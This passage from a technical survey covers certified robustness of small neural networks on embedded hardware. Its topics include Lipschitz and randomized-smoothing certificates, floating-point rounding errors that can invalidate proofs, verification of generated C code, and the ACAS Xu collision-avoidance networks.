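An ℓ2 certificate guarantees a smaller radius in the ℓ∞ norm, because changing each of d inputs by up to ε can produce an ℓ2 change as large as ε√d. For a digit image with 784 pixels, an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.011, or 2.7 brightness levels. With five sensor inputs, the same conversion divides the radius by just 2.2.

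### Why the constant is often too large

Multiplying the norms usually overestimates how much a network can stretch a change, because a change can rarely point in the worst direction for every layer. Suppose one layer doubles its first value and halves its second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each matrix has a norm of 2, so the product of the norms is 4. But the two layers together leave every positive input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. These overestimates multiply across the layers of a deep network.

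The constant also has to hold for all inputs, including regions where the network is much steeper than it is near the current input. For example, the two-neuron network from the earlier sections has z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and margin c − h₁ − h₂. Its weight matrix and its last layer both have norm √2, so K = 2, which is the exact slope of the margin where both neurons are on. At the input (−1, 0) both neurons are off, and small changes don't affect the margin. With c = 1, the test certifies a radius of 0.5 there, although the network is robust up to about 1.41.

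Training can reduce both problems. Brau and colleagues review networks whose layers all have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Many of these networks use orthogonal matrices, which scale every direction equally, so multiplying the matrices' norms gives the exact Lipschitz constant of their product. The ReLUs between the matrices can still make this estimate too large for the whole network.

The methods for building these layers differ in what they require at run time:

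- A penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix pushes W towards orthogonality during training. It doesn't get there exactly, so the engineer still has to compute the norms afterwards.
- A formula can turn unconstrained parameters into a matrix with norm at most 1. For dense layers, the engineer applies it once after training and stores the result, so the device runs an ordinary network. Some convolutional versions cost more, because they evaluate a series or two Fourier transforms in every layer for each input.
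- An optimiser can keep the matrices orthogonal at every training step, as in LipNeXt, the billion-parameter design described earlier.

A small constant is useful only if the margins are large enough. If the whole vector of scores has Lipschitz constant L, the difference between two scores can change by at most √2·L per unit of input change. A suitable training loss is therefore

max(0, √2·Lε − m).

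For L = 1 and ε = 0.5, this loss raises every margin m below 0.71. Brau and colleagues note that a network trained without regard to its margins can have certificates that are correct but close to zero.

Bounding the whole network at once by semidefinite programming controls the Lipschitz constant more tightly, but it scales poorly. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) reduces the computation by breaking the global constraint into smaller ones for each layer, projected onto random low-dimensional subspaces.

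### A formally verified certifier

The Lipschitz test takes only a few lines of code, but Tobler and colleagues found serious errors in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. It certified inputs as robust when all their output scores were equal, even though such inputs lie exactly on a decision boundary. It could also underestimate the Lipschitz constants of networks with small weights. On a digit classifier built to exploit this underestimation, it reported 98.42% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images.

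Tobler and colleagues therefore wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. They proved two main properties:

- The program that prepares the constants never returns one that is too small.
- The run-time check returns "certified" only if every input within ε of the original gets the same class.

The proofs assume a few standard facts of linear algebra, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality used in step 4. They cover fully connected ReLU networks without biases. They also assume that the network runs in exact real arithmetic, so rounding on the device can invalidate a certificate.

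The power method, the usual way to compute a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an unsafe constant. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Each step replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares the spectral norm. After n steps, the method takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm, and then takes the 2ⁿ-th root to undo the squaring. For a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2, the estimates are 2.236 with no steps, 2.031 after one and 2.001 after two.

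They tested the certifier on three networks trained with the method of Leino and colleagues, which includes the constants in the training loss. The parameter counts follow from the layer sizes.

| | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 216,000 | 399,000 | 1.8 million |
| ℓ2 radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Clean accuracy | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
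| Time to prepare the constants | 17 min | 20 min | 19 h |

The formal guarantee lowered these certified accuracies by at most 0.22 points compared with the unverified certifier on the same networks. On digits, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the predictions were robust, and the certifier proved 95.74% robust. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker than that of the largest LipNeXt network, which reached 81.7% certified accuracy at the same radius but had about 280 times as many parameters and used extra training images.

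At 8 bits per parameter, the digit and clothing networks would fit in the flash of the Cortex-M4, and the CIFAR-10 network would just fit on the M7. Rounding the weights changes their norms, so the engineer would have to recompute the constants for the rounded network.

Checking an output takes about 8 ms on a 2021 laptop, including reading and printing text. The time grows linearly with the number of classes and doesn't depend on the network's size. For ten classes, the check needs fewer than 50 comparisons and about ten each of subtractions, multiplications and sign changes, so the arithmetic probably accounts for little of the 8 ms.

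The certifier avoids rounding errors by storing every number as an exact fraction. The numerator and denominator can grow to any length, so the time and memory each operation takes can vary, and a microcontroller would have to do this arithmetic in software. However, most of the exact arithmetic is in preparing the constants, which a server can do. A simpler run-time check could store each Kε rounded up to a fixed-width integer and compare it with integer scores. Rounding up keeps the test sound, but the new code would need its own proof.

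*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shortens the preparation by using ordinary 64-bit floating-point numbers and tracking the rounding error. Computing the CIFAR-10 norms this way takes 19.5 seconds instead of hours. On five image networks, Murray's check takes 2 to 16 ms per input on a laptop processor, while linear relaxation takes 92 to 547 ms on a server GPU.

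The faster Lipschitz test is sometimes the more precise one. On the clothing network, in real arithmetic, it gives a certified accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 49.4% for linear relaxation, even though the relaxation had to cover only a small ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball. On CIFAR-10, linear relaxation does better, with 41.3% against 36.0%. The training of all these networks was designed for the Lipschitz test, which probably favours it.

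Murray found that attacks succeeded on at least 33.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images, while the test certified 46.1%. The remaining 20.5% are undecided, which Murray takes as a sign that the global constant is too loose.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the weights and works with any classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard version. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and predicts the most common class. Moving the input a short distance shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the vote can't change abruptly. If the winning class has a probability of at least p > ½, the vote is robust up to an ℓ2 radius of

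R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.64.

The device can only estimate the true probability. A small first sample selects the likely winner, and a larger one gives a lower bound p on its probability that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. If p is no more than ½, the method abstains. The guarantee is therefore statistical, and a device that issued one certificate per second at 99.9% confidence could issue up to 86 false ones per day on average. The certificate applies to the noisy vote, so the device has to use that vote as its prediction instead of a single run of the network.

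Even if every noisy copy gets the same class, the number of passes limits the radius. The table gives this limit at 99.9% confidence, with the time needed if each pass takes 10 ms:

| Noisy passes | Largest certifiable radius | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.82σ | 0.3 s |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1 s |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 10 s |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 100 s |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 17 min |

The last hundredfold increase in passes raises the limit by only about 55%. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that cutting the number of passes by a factor of 10 to 100 commonly shrinks the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. Still, 1,000 passes of 10 ms each take too long for most control loops. Smoothing is more realistic for very small networks, such as the collision-avoidance network, where 1,000 passes might take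 60 ms plus the time to generate the noise.

Certifying whole test sets this way also takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), drawing 100,000 samples for each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or about 108 seconds per image. *RRISE* instead trains a second network to predict the result of the vote and calibrates its radii once, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability.

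### Measurements on embedded hardware

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, timed smoothing with 100,000 samples on two small computers. On a Raspberry Pi 4, certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 240 seconds with ShuffleNet, a compact network, and 691 seconds with SqueezeNet, another compact network. On a Jetson Orin Nano, which has a GPU, it took 33 seconds with SqueezeNet and 92 seconds with a 110-layer network. Both computers have several gigabytes of memory, around ten thousand times the SRAM of the Cortex-M7.

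Their own method reduced these times to between 0.9 and 2.8 seconds. It runs the network once, approximates it near the input with a linear function, and samples from a simpler probability distribution. The confidence bound covers the error from sampling that distribution, but not the error from approximating the network's response to noise.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 classified 8.4% of images correctly and certified 4.8% at radius 0.25. The reported figures for the faster method were 85.4% and 83.4%. The standard estimate used 100,000 samples, so sampling error is far too small to explain the gap, and the faster method's certificates can't describe the same vote over noisy copies of each image. Its speed is therefore weak evidence that sound certification is practical on these devices.

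There seem to be no published measurements of the energy or memory that certification uses on embedded hardware, or of its running time on a microcontroller. *Benchmarking the Energy Cost of Assurance in Neuromorphic Edge Robotics* (2026) measures energy and delay on a low-power chip, and total delay stays within a 5 ms limit, but the defences it tests provide no certificates. An engineer can estimate the running time of IBP and the Lipschitz test from the operation counts above, but would have to measure their energy use on the device.

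## When the running code differs from the proved model

A proof in real arithmetic covers the mathematical function that the weights define, but the device runs a program that only approximates this function. The program's output depends on the number format, the order of the additions, the compiler and the libraries, and most proofs leave all of these out.

### Where the differences come from

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so just above 16,777,216 (2²⁴) the format contains only even numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 should give 16,777,217, but the processor rounds this back to 16,777,216. The same three numbers can therefore have two different sums:

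(1 + 1) + 16,777,216 = 16,777,218

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

In 64-bit arithmetic, both orders give 16,777,218.

Each neuron adds up dozens or thousands of products, and the order depends on the software. A simple loop adds them from first to last, while a GPU computes many partial sums at once and may combine them in a different order on each run. Libraries also use different algorithms for convolutions. ONNX, the usual file format for exchanging trained networks, doesn't specify the order of operations. Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero to save time. Murray found that the machine-learning library TensorFlow does this in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, with no supported way to turn it off.

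Lower precision makes rounding errors larger. Rounding changes a result by up to about one part in 17 million in 32-bit floats and one part in 2,048 in 16-bit floats.

### False certificates in trained networks

Murray tested how much this difference matters for the formally verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues. The certifier uses exact fractions, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network itself. Its Lipschitz constants are also usually too large, which might have left enough margin to cover the rounding error.

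Murray found false certificates for all three image networks in 32-bit arithmetic, but at tiny ℓ2 radii, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii were between about 0.0004 and 0.009. At the radii that Tobler and colleagues had used, 0.141 to 0.3, an attack restricted to ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false certificate for any test image. Rounding therefore seems unlikely to invalidate many certificates for networks like these in 32-bit arithmetic.

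The risk is greater if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray altered the networks so that their rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while the exact function hardly changed. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The attack now refuted 24 of those certificates, as well as 204 (2.5%) for the clothing network and 370 (7.9%) for the CIFAR-10 network.

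### Networks that react to their environment

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently on different computers. They started from a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and added neurons that react to the number format or the order of addition. With the same weights and test images, the network classifies 98.11% of the images correctly in one environment and 0.11% in another.

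The three order-sensitive networks ran in eight environments, one for each combination of library (PyTorch or Flux), processor (CPU or GPU) and batch size (one or ten images). On the GPU with PyTorch, increasing the batch size from one to ten raised one network's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

They then checked 100 images with eight verifiers: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They ran β-CROWN in three configurations, so there were ten verifier setups in total. A verifier that covered every possible environment would have certified none of the images.

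| What the network reacts to | Environments that triggered it | Verifier configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | either 32-bit or 64-bit, by design | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

Even careful interval arithmetic can fail on the sum above. If a verifier computes (1 + 1) + 16,777,216, every step is exact and its interval contains only 16,777,218. A device that adds in the other order gets 16,777,216, which lies outside the interval. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the device's output if the verifier follows the device's order, precision and rounding. This guarantee does not apply if the order is unknown or changes between runs.

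These tests are severe because the verifiers had no information about where the networks would run, and none of the eight environments triggered the hardest network. The results are little evidence of how often an honestly trained network fails, but they are a good reason not to rely on a real-arithmetic proof for a network from an untrusted source.

The remedy is also more practical on a microcontroller than on a GPU, because a single processor running one compiled program normally adds numbers in the same order every time, and a verifier could follow that order. Integer addition gives the same sum in any order unless a number overflows, which is one advantage of the integer-network proofs described earlier.

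### Choosing a reference environment

The organisers of the verification competition face the same problem when a tool reports a counterexample. The rival class may score slightly higher than the original class in real arithmetic, but lower once the computation is rounded. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues therefore ran every reported input on a CPU through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes ONNX networks.

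The input now has to lie exactly within the permitted region, as mentioned earlier, but the output can miss the property's constraints by up to 0.0001. Suppose a counterexample requires the rival class to lead by at least zero:

- If the reference run gives a lead of 0.00005, the counterexample is correct. Any tool that claimed a proof loses points.
- If it gives −0.00005, the tool still earns full points, but the result can't count against another tool's proof.
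- If it gives −0.001, the counterexample is incorrect.

Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. It prevents a tolerance from causing a true property to be counted as false, and it avoids penalizing tools for small rounding differences. The rule makes the competition reproducible, but the reference run is itself a rounded calculation, so a borderline case could come out differently with another version of ONNX Runtime or on another processor. An engineer's device will rarely run the version used in the competition, so borderline results need a separate check on the device.

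### Adding the rounding error to the certificate

Murray's own certifier avoids the need to know the order of addition by bounding the rounding error for every order. The ordinary Lipschitz test, described in the previous section, certifies a prediction if its margin is greater than Kε. Murray's version requires

computed margin > Kε + E₁ + E₂.

The two extra terms come from comparing the original input x with an altered input x′:

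1. The computed margin at x may be up to E₁ higher than the exact margin.
2. The exact margin falls by at most Kε between x and x′.
3. The computed margin at x′ may be up to E₂ lower than the exact margin there.

With a computed margin of 1.5, K = 3 and ε = 0.4, the margin exceeds the ordinary test's threshold of Kε = 1.2 by 0.3. The certificate still holds if E₁ + E₂ is below 0.3. A larger K could not replace these error terms, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close the two inputs are.

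Murray calculates the error terms layer by layer. Leaving out the biases and some very small terms, the rule is

new error = a × old error + b × size of the incoming values.

The constant a is close to the layer's spectral norm, and b accounts for the rounding error that the layer adds. For a neuron with n inputs, b is roughly proportional to n times the relative rounding error. With 3,072 inputs, that product is about 0.0002 in 32-bit floats but 1.5 in 16-bit floats, where the possible error is larger than the values. The certifier also checks that no number in the calculation can overflow.

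The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, except for an extension for software that replaces tiny numbers with zero. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no formal proof of correctness, but its real-arithmetic results exactly match those of Tobler and colleagues' verified program.

The table gives certified accuracy for six fully connected networks. The last two rows are for handwritten letters and digits. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 28 input values.

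| Task | Real arithmetic | 32-bit floats | 32-bit floats, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Clothing | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

Nothing was lost in 64-bit floats, but the certifier could not certify any inputs in 16-bit floats. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and measured how far the 32-bit values were from the 64-bit values. These measurements replace part of the worst-case bound, and the certificates remain sound. An engineer can take them on a server before release. A device that certifies its own predictions in 32-bit arithmetic would get the lower figures in the middle column.

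CIFAR-10 lost by far the most because its inputs are large relative to the certified radius. The 62-class character network has the same hidden layers and lost less than one point, so network size doesn't explain the difference. In the ℓ2 norm, a CIFAR-10 image is about 200 times as long as the radius, compared with about 35 times for a character image. Rounding errors grow with the size of the values, while Kε grows only with the radius. On average, the two error terms together were slightly larger than Kε for CIFAR-10 but only 8% of it for the characters.

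### Whether smaller networks lose less

To isolate the effect of width, Murray trained four networks on the HIGGS data, each with five hidden layers of 128, 256, 512 or 1,024 units. In real arithmetic, the certifier certified about 82.5% of each network's predictions, including wrong ones. Accounting for 32-bit rounding lowered that share by 0.42 points at the smallest width and 5.93 points at the largest. With the 64-bit measurements, the drop was never more than 1.4 points.

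The narrower networks lost less, as the error formula predicts, because their neurons add up fewer products. The narrowest has about 69,000 weights, which take up 278 KB as 32-bit floats and would fit in the flash of the three-dollar Cortex-M4. These results cover one task and one network per width. The losses measure how much the error bound grows, which can be much more than the actual rounding error.

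Murray did not test networks narrower than 128 units. For a layer with 50 inputs, the number of inputs times the rounding error would be only 0.024 in 16-bit floats, so some 16-bit certificates may be possible for networks like those used for collision avoidance.

Allowing for rounding can reduce certified accuracy much more for linear relaxation than for the Lipschitz test. Murray ran a GPU version of DeepPoly with an allowance for 32-bit rounding. Its certified accuracy fell from 41.3% to 3.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.4% to 17.5% on clothing, though only from 97.1% to 96.7% on digits. The allowance was deliberately too small, so a fully sound version could not have done better. DeepPoly's analysis includes a rounding error for every product, and these errors compound through the layers, whereas Murray's method carries one number per layer.

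### Verifying the C program

All of these methods still analyse a description of the network, whereas a software verifier analyses the program itself. It applies the rules of C and the machine's number format, and can check for memory errors and overflow as well as wrong outputs.

A property that holds for the model can fail in the program. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because rounding makes the denominator grow more than the numerator.

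Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers. For the larger networks, they generated the code with two tools that convert trained networks into C for microcontrollers. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no answer for the rest. The table shows the averages for four of the nine groups:

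| Type of program | Programs | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers with 2 to 10 values | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Controllers from reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% |

CBMC returned the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 incorrect ones, all false alarms. It returned "unsafe" in 426 of its 492 verdicts, so some of the correct ones may be luck. PeSCo reported ten unsafe programs as safe, which is a more dangerous error than a false alarm.

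Among the tools that made no errors, ESBMC had the best score, with 162 correct answers. In one group of networks with two hidden layers, it proved true properties only where the layers had four units. Those networks have fewer than 80 parameters, by Manino and colleagues' formula. Among the SAT ReLU networks, it solved all those with five variables, four of those with eight, and none of the larger ones. The SAT ReLU networks it solved have at most about 700 parameters.

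Model-level tools can handle far more, including the competition's similar SAT ReLU networks of up to 35,000 parameters. But they solve an easier problem, since they ignore rounding and would not detect a fault like the one in SoftSign.

Mathematical functions such as the exponential are also a problem, because the C standard leaves their exact results to each library. Manino and colleagues added the source code of these functions to the programs. This removed many false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka but gave the verifiers more code to analyse, and overall performance hardly improved. A ReLU network that compares raw scores avoids this problem because it needs no exponentials.

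Progress has been uneven. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and ten incorrect ones, while the 2026 version gave 114 correct answers and no incorrect ones. For now, software verifiers are useful mainly for checking individual layers and activation functions.

### Generating code within a proved error

An engineer can decide how much error the application can tolerate and generate code that stays within that limit, rather than verify code after it is written. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) do this for neural controllers in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*.

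One of their examples is a robot at distance p from a wall. Every T seconds it chooses a speed v towards the wall. In exact arithmetic, the rule Tv ≤ p prevents a collision. If the robot can't reverse, however, the only safe speed at p = 0 is zero, and any positive speed error causes a crash. If it can reverse, it can allow for a speed error of up to δ by choosing v so that T(v + δ) ≤ p.

The method has three steps:

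1. Prove that the control rule always leaves at least one action that stays safe with an error of up to δ.
2. Verify that the real-valued network always chooses such an action.
3. Generate fixed-point code whose output provably stays within δ of the real-valued network's output.

The first two steps cover the controller's operation for any length of time, provided the model of the physics is correct. The third step uses Daisy, a program that chooses the number of bits for each variable and bounds the rounding error. A larger δ allows fewer bits. For the robot, a 32-bit version of a simple control formula had an error of about 0.000005 and took 68 clock cycles. The safety proof allowed an error of 0.25, and Daisy met that bound with at most 17 bits and 30 cycles.

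Teuber and colleagues then applied the method to adaptive cruise control and to two networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions by climbing or descending. They compiled the code for an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, and took the cycle counts from the compiler.

| Network | ReLUs | Verification, exact output | Verification, output error up to δ | Code generation | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
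| Cruise control, any acceleration | 256 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h | 567 |
| Cruise control, three actions | 256 | 59 s | 1 min | 2.0 h | 579 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 270 | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h | 655 |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 270 | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h | 656 |

The first step exposed a fault in the existing rule for cruise control. The rule relied on the car braking at exactly full strength, so any weaker braking could make it unsafe. Teuber and colleagues had to change the rule and prove the new version safe before they could verify the network.

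A controller that picks one of several actions needs a different argument, since near a decision boundary any error can change the action. The proof can allow this change as long as it shows that every action the error could produce is safe in that situation.

The shorter word lengths that worked for the robot did not work for the networks. The cruise-control code needed 29 to 32 bits for its variables, and collision avoidance needed 42 bits with a uniform word length. Varying the length saved only 2% to 6% of the bits and almost no time. An FPGA can use 42-bit numbers directly, but a 32-bit microcontroller would need two words for each. The method can handle networks this small, but the resulting code uses far more than the 8 bits that embedded engineers usually want.

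### From the model to the device

For a certificate to apply to a device, an engineer has to establish all of the following:

- The verifier checked the same weights that the device stores, after any pruning, rounding or file conversion.
- The proof covers every input that the sensor and preprocessing code can produce, including their own errors.
- Nothing in the calculation overflows, and the program's margin stays close enough to the model's that rounding cannot use up the proved margin. A proof about the integer program itself also meets this condition.
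- The compiled program uses the number format, library functions and treatment of tiny numbers that the proof assumes, and the same order of addition if the proof depends on it.
- The verifier's own calculations are sound.

Teuber and colleagues cover sensor errors and rounding, but their guarantee relies on Daisy, their own code-processing steps and the FPGA compiler. Murray covers rounding and overflow for 32-bit floats but assumes standard arithmetic, and leaves combined operations and hardware-specific code to future work. Neither proves that the compiled program on a microcontroller performs the operations in the proof. Comparing the device's outputs with those of an exact simulation on many inputs would probably reveal a wrong compiler setting, but it wouldn't prove that the outputs match on every input.

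## Where small certified networks are used or tested

Researchers have verified small networks that steer aircraft and drones, read medical sensors, recognise road signs and filter text. All of these networks are prototypes or research benchmarks. Aviation work is the most advanced, but the standard that would allow neural networks to be used in aviation is still unfinished.

The proofs also cover properties other than robustness. Monotonicity requires the output to move in only one direction as an input rises. Control safety requires a controller to choose an acceptable action in every situation within a given range, so an expert must first define which actions are acceptable.

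| Application | Parameters per network | Inputs | Properties | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,305 | 5 | control safety | simulation and embedded boards |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | robustness, monotonicity, output range | industry benchmark |
| Gliding drone | 77 | 6 | control safety, robustness | simulation |
| Heartbeat classification | about 31,000 | 320 | robustness | recorded data |
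| Seizure detection | – | 2,048 | robustness | recorded data |
| Traffic signs | 905,000–1.8 million, nearly all 1-bit | 2,700–12,288 | robustness | benchmark |
| Text filters | 4,226 | 30 | robustness | benchmark |

### Why a collision-avoidance table became 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of approaching aircraft and advise how to avoid them. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends only on the current one, the chosen action and chance. They computed a score for each advisory in each situation and stored the scores in a table.

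Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time τ until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system advises either "clear of conflict" or a turn to the left or right, which can be weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, started from a version 180 times smaller, which had 120 million situations with five scores each. At four bytes per score, that is 2.4 GB. Certifying new hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, even though computers with that much memory are easy to buy, so Julian and colleagues aimed for existing avionics, where they considered anything below 120 MB small enough.

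The first attempt was a single network with about 600,000 parameters, which needs only 2.4 MB of storage. Its preferred advisory differed from the table's in 2% of situations. But it took 50 times as long as a table lookup, and the system may have to evaluate hundreds of situations per second when up to 30 intruders are nearby. Pruning did not solve this, because removing 60% of the connections doubled the errors.

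Julian and colleagues replaced the single large network with 45 smaller ones, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes five inputs, and only one has to run for a given situation. Their networks had six hidden layers of 45 units, while the version that verification researchers use has 50 units per layer. Together, the 45 networks take up about as much memory as the single large one, and they ran 3% faster than the table.

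In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Julian and colleagues traced part of the increase to a penalty that caused abrupt jumps in the table's scores, because small networks represent such jumps poorly. They removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output. They also trained the networks to match the advisories that the table gives after the system's later adjustments. The final networks had a rate of 1.45, practically the same as the table's, but they reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

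### What the ten properties say

Simulation can't cover every situation, so Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to verify on these networks when they introduced Reluplex in 2017. The networks recommend the advisory with the lowest score.

| Property | Situation | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | The score of "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit |
| 2 | Intruder distant and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score |
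| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | The network does not advise "clear of conflict" |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | The network does not advise "clear of conflict" |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn |
| 6 | Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left |
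| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left turn |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | "Clear of conflict" |

All ten are control-safety properties. They are similar in form to robustness properties, since each one gives a range for every input and a condition on the scores, but the ranges cover a whole class of encounters instead of the neighbourhood of one input. Ladner and colleagues check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for the 186 cases mentioned earlier. Some of the original proofs took days, but the best verifiers now decide every case within two minutes, including 47 in which the network violates the property.

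### Why a proof about the network is not enough

The verifier analyses the scores for one exact situation, but the aircraft's sensors are imprecise. ACAS Xu therefore considers several possible situations, weights them by their probability and averages their scores. An average can break a property that every single situation satisfies. Suppose two situations are equally likely and have these scores:

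| | Clear of conflict | Weak left | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation A | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Situation B | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The network gives a turn the best score in both situations, as property 3 would require, but "clear of conflict" has the best average score. Adding up the scores for several intruders can have the same effect. The system also adjusts the scores after the network computes them, for example to keep a strong alert from ending too early. A proof about the raw scores does not cover these adjustments.

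Collisions also depend on the sequence of advisories and how the aircraft responds to them, so a series of advisories that each look reasonable could still steer two aircraft into each other. A proof that rules this out has to combine the network with a model of the aircraft's motion, as Teuber and colleagues did for their two climb-and-descend advisory networks. Another benchmark in the 2026 competition, cersyve, covers nine small control tasks. Each of its network files combines the controller with the system's motion and the safety constraints. The verifier must show, for every state within set bounds, that the system meets the constraints and cannot leave the safe region. These networks have two to six inputs and 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

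The ACAS Xu networks only approximate the lookup tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of situations where the table's advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of those where it was a turn. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since Julian and colleagues' networks also disagreed with their table but nearly matched its collision rate in simulation.

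### Storing the corrections

A designer who wants the network to agree exactly with the original table can store corrections for its mistakes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, run the network on every entry of the original table and save the entries it gets wrong. On the aircraft, the program looks in this smaller table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing. If the original table has a million entries and the network reproduces 97% of them, the program stores 30,000 corrections.

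A larger network makes fewer mistakes that need correcting, but the network itself takes up more memory. Christensen and colleagues searched for the best balance on HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units worked best. Including the corrections for the network's mistakes, the total size fell by a factor of almost 1,000 for HCAS and more than 10 for VCAS. The real systems will be harder to compress, since their tables can be up to 10,000 times larger, and HCAS assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second.

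Their check covers only the grid points of the table. This is enough if the device rounds every measurement to the nearest grid point before running the network, but otherwise the network could give a different answer between two points. An earlier version of the method covered the space between grid points by dividing part of ACAS Xu's input range into 304,000 boxes. DeepPoly checked whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and two complete verifiers examined the boxes it couldn't settle. Any box without a proof went into the correction table. A more precise verifier saves memory in that design because fewer boxes where the network is correct go into the correction table.

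### Replacing the networks with decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues compress the table without loss, using binary decision diagrams instead of a network. These diagrams work like flow charts of yes/no tests. For the formula "(x and y) or (y and z)", a diagram can test y first. If y is false, the formula is false. Otherwise, the diagram tests x, and then tests z only if x is false. These three tests replace a truth table with eight rows, and in a larger diagram, many paths can share the same later tests.

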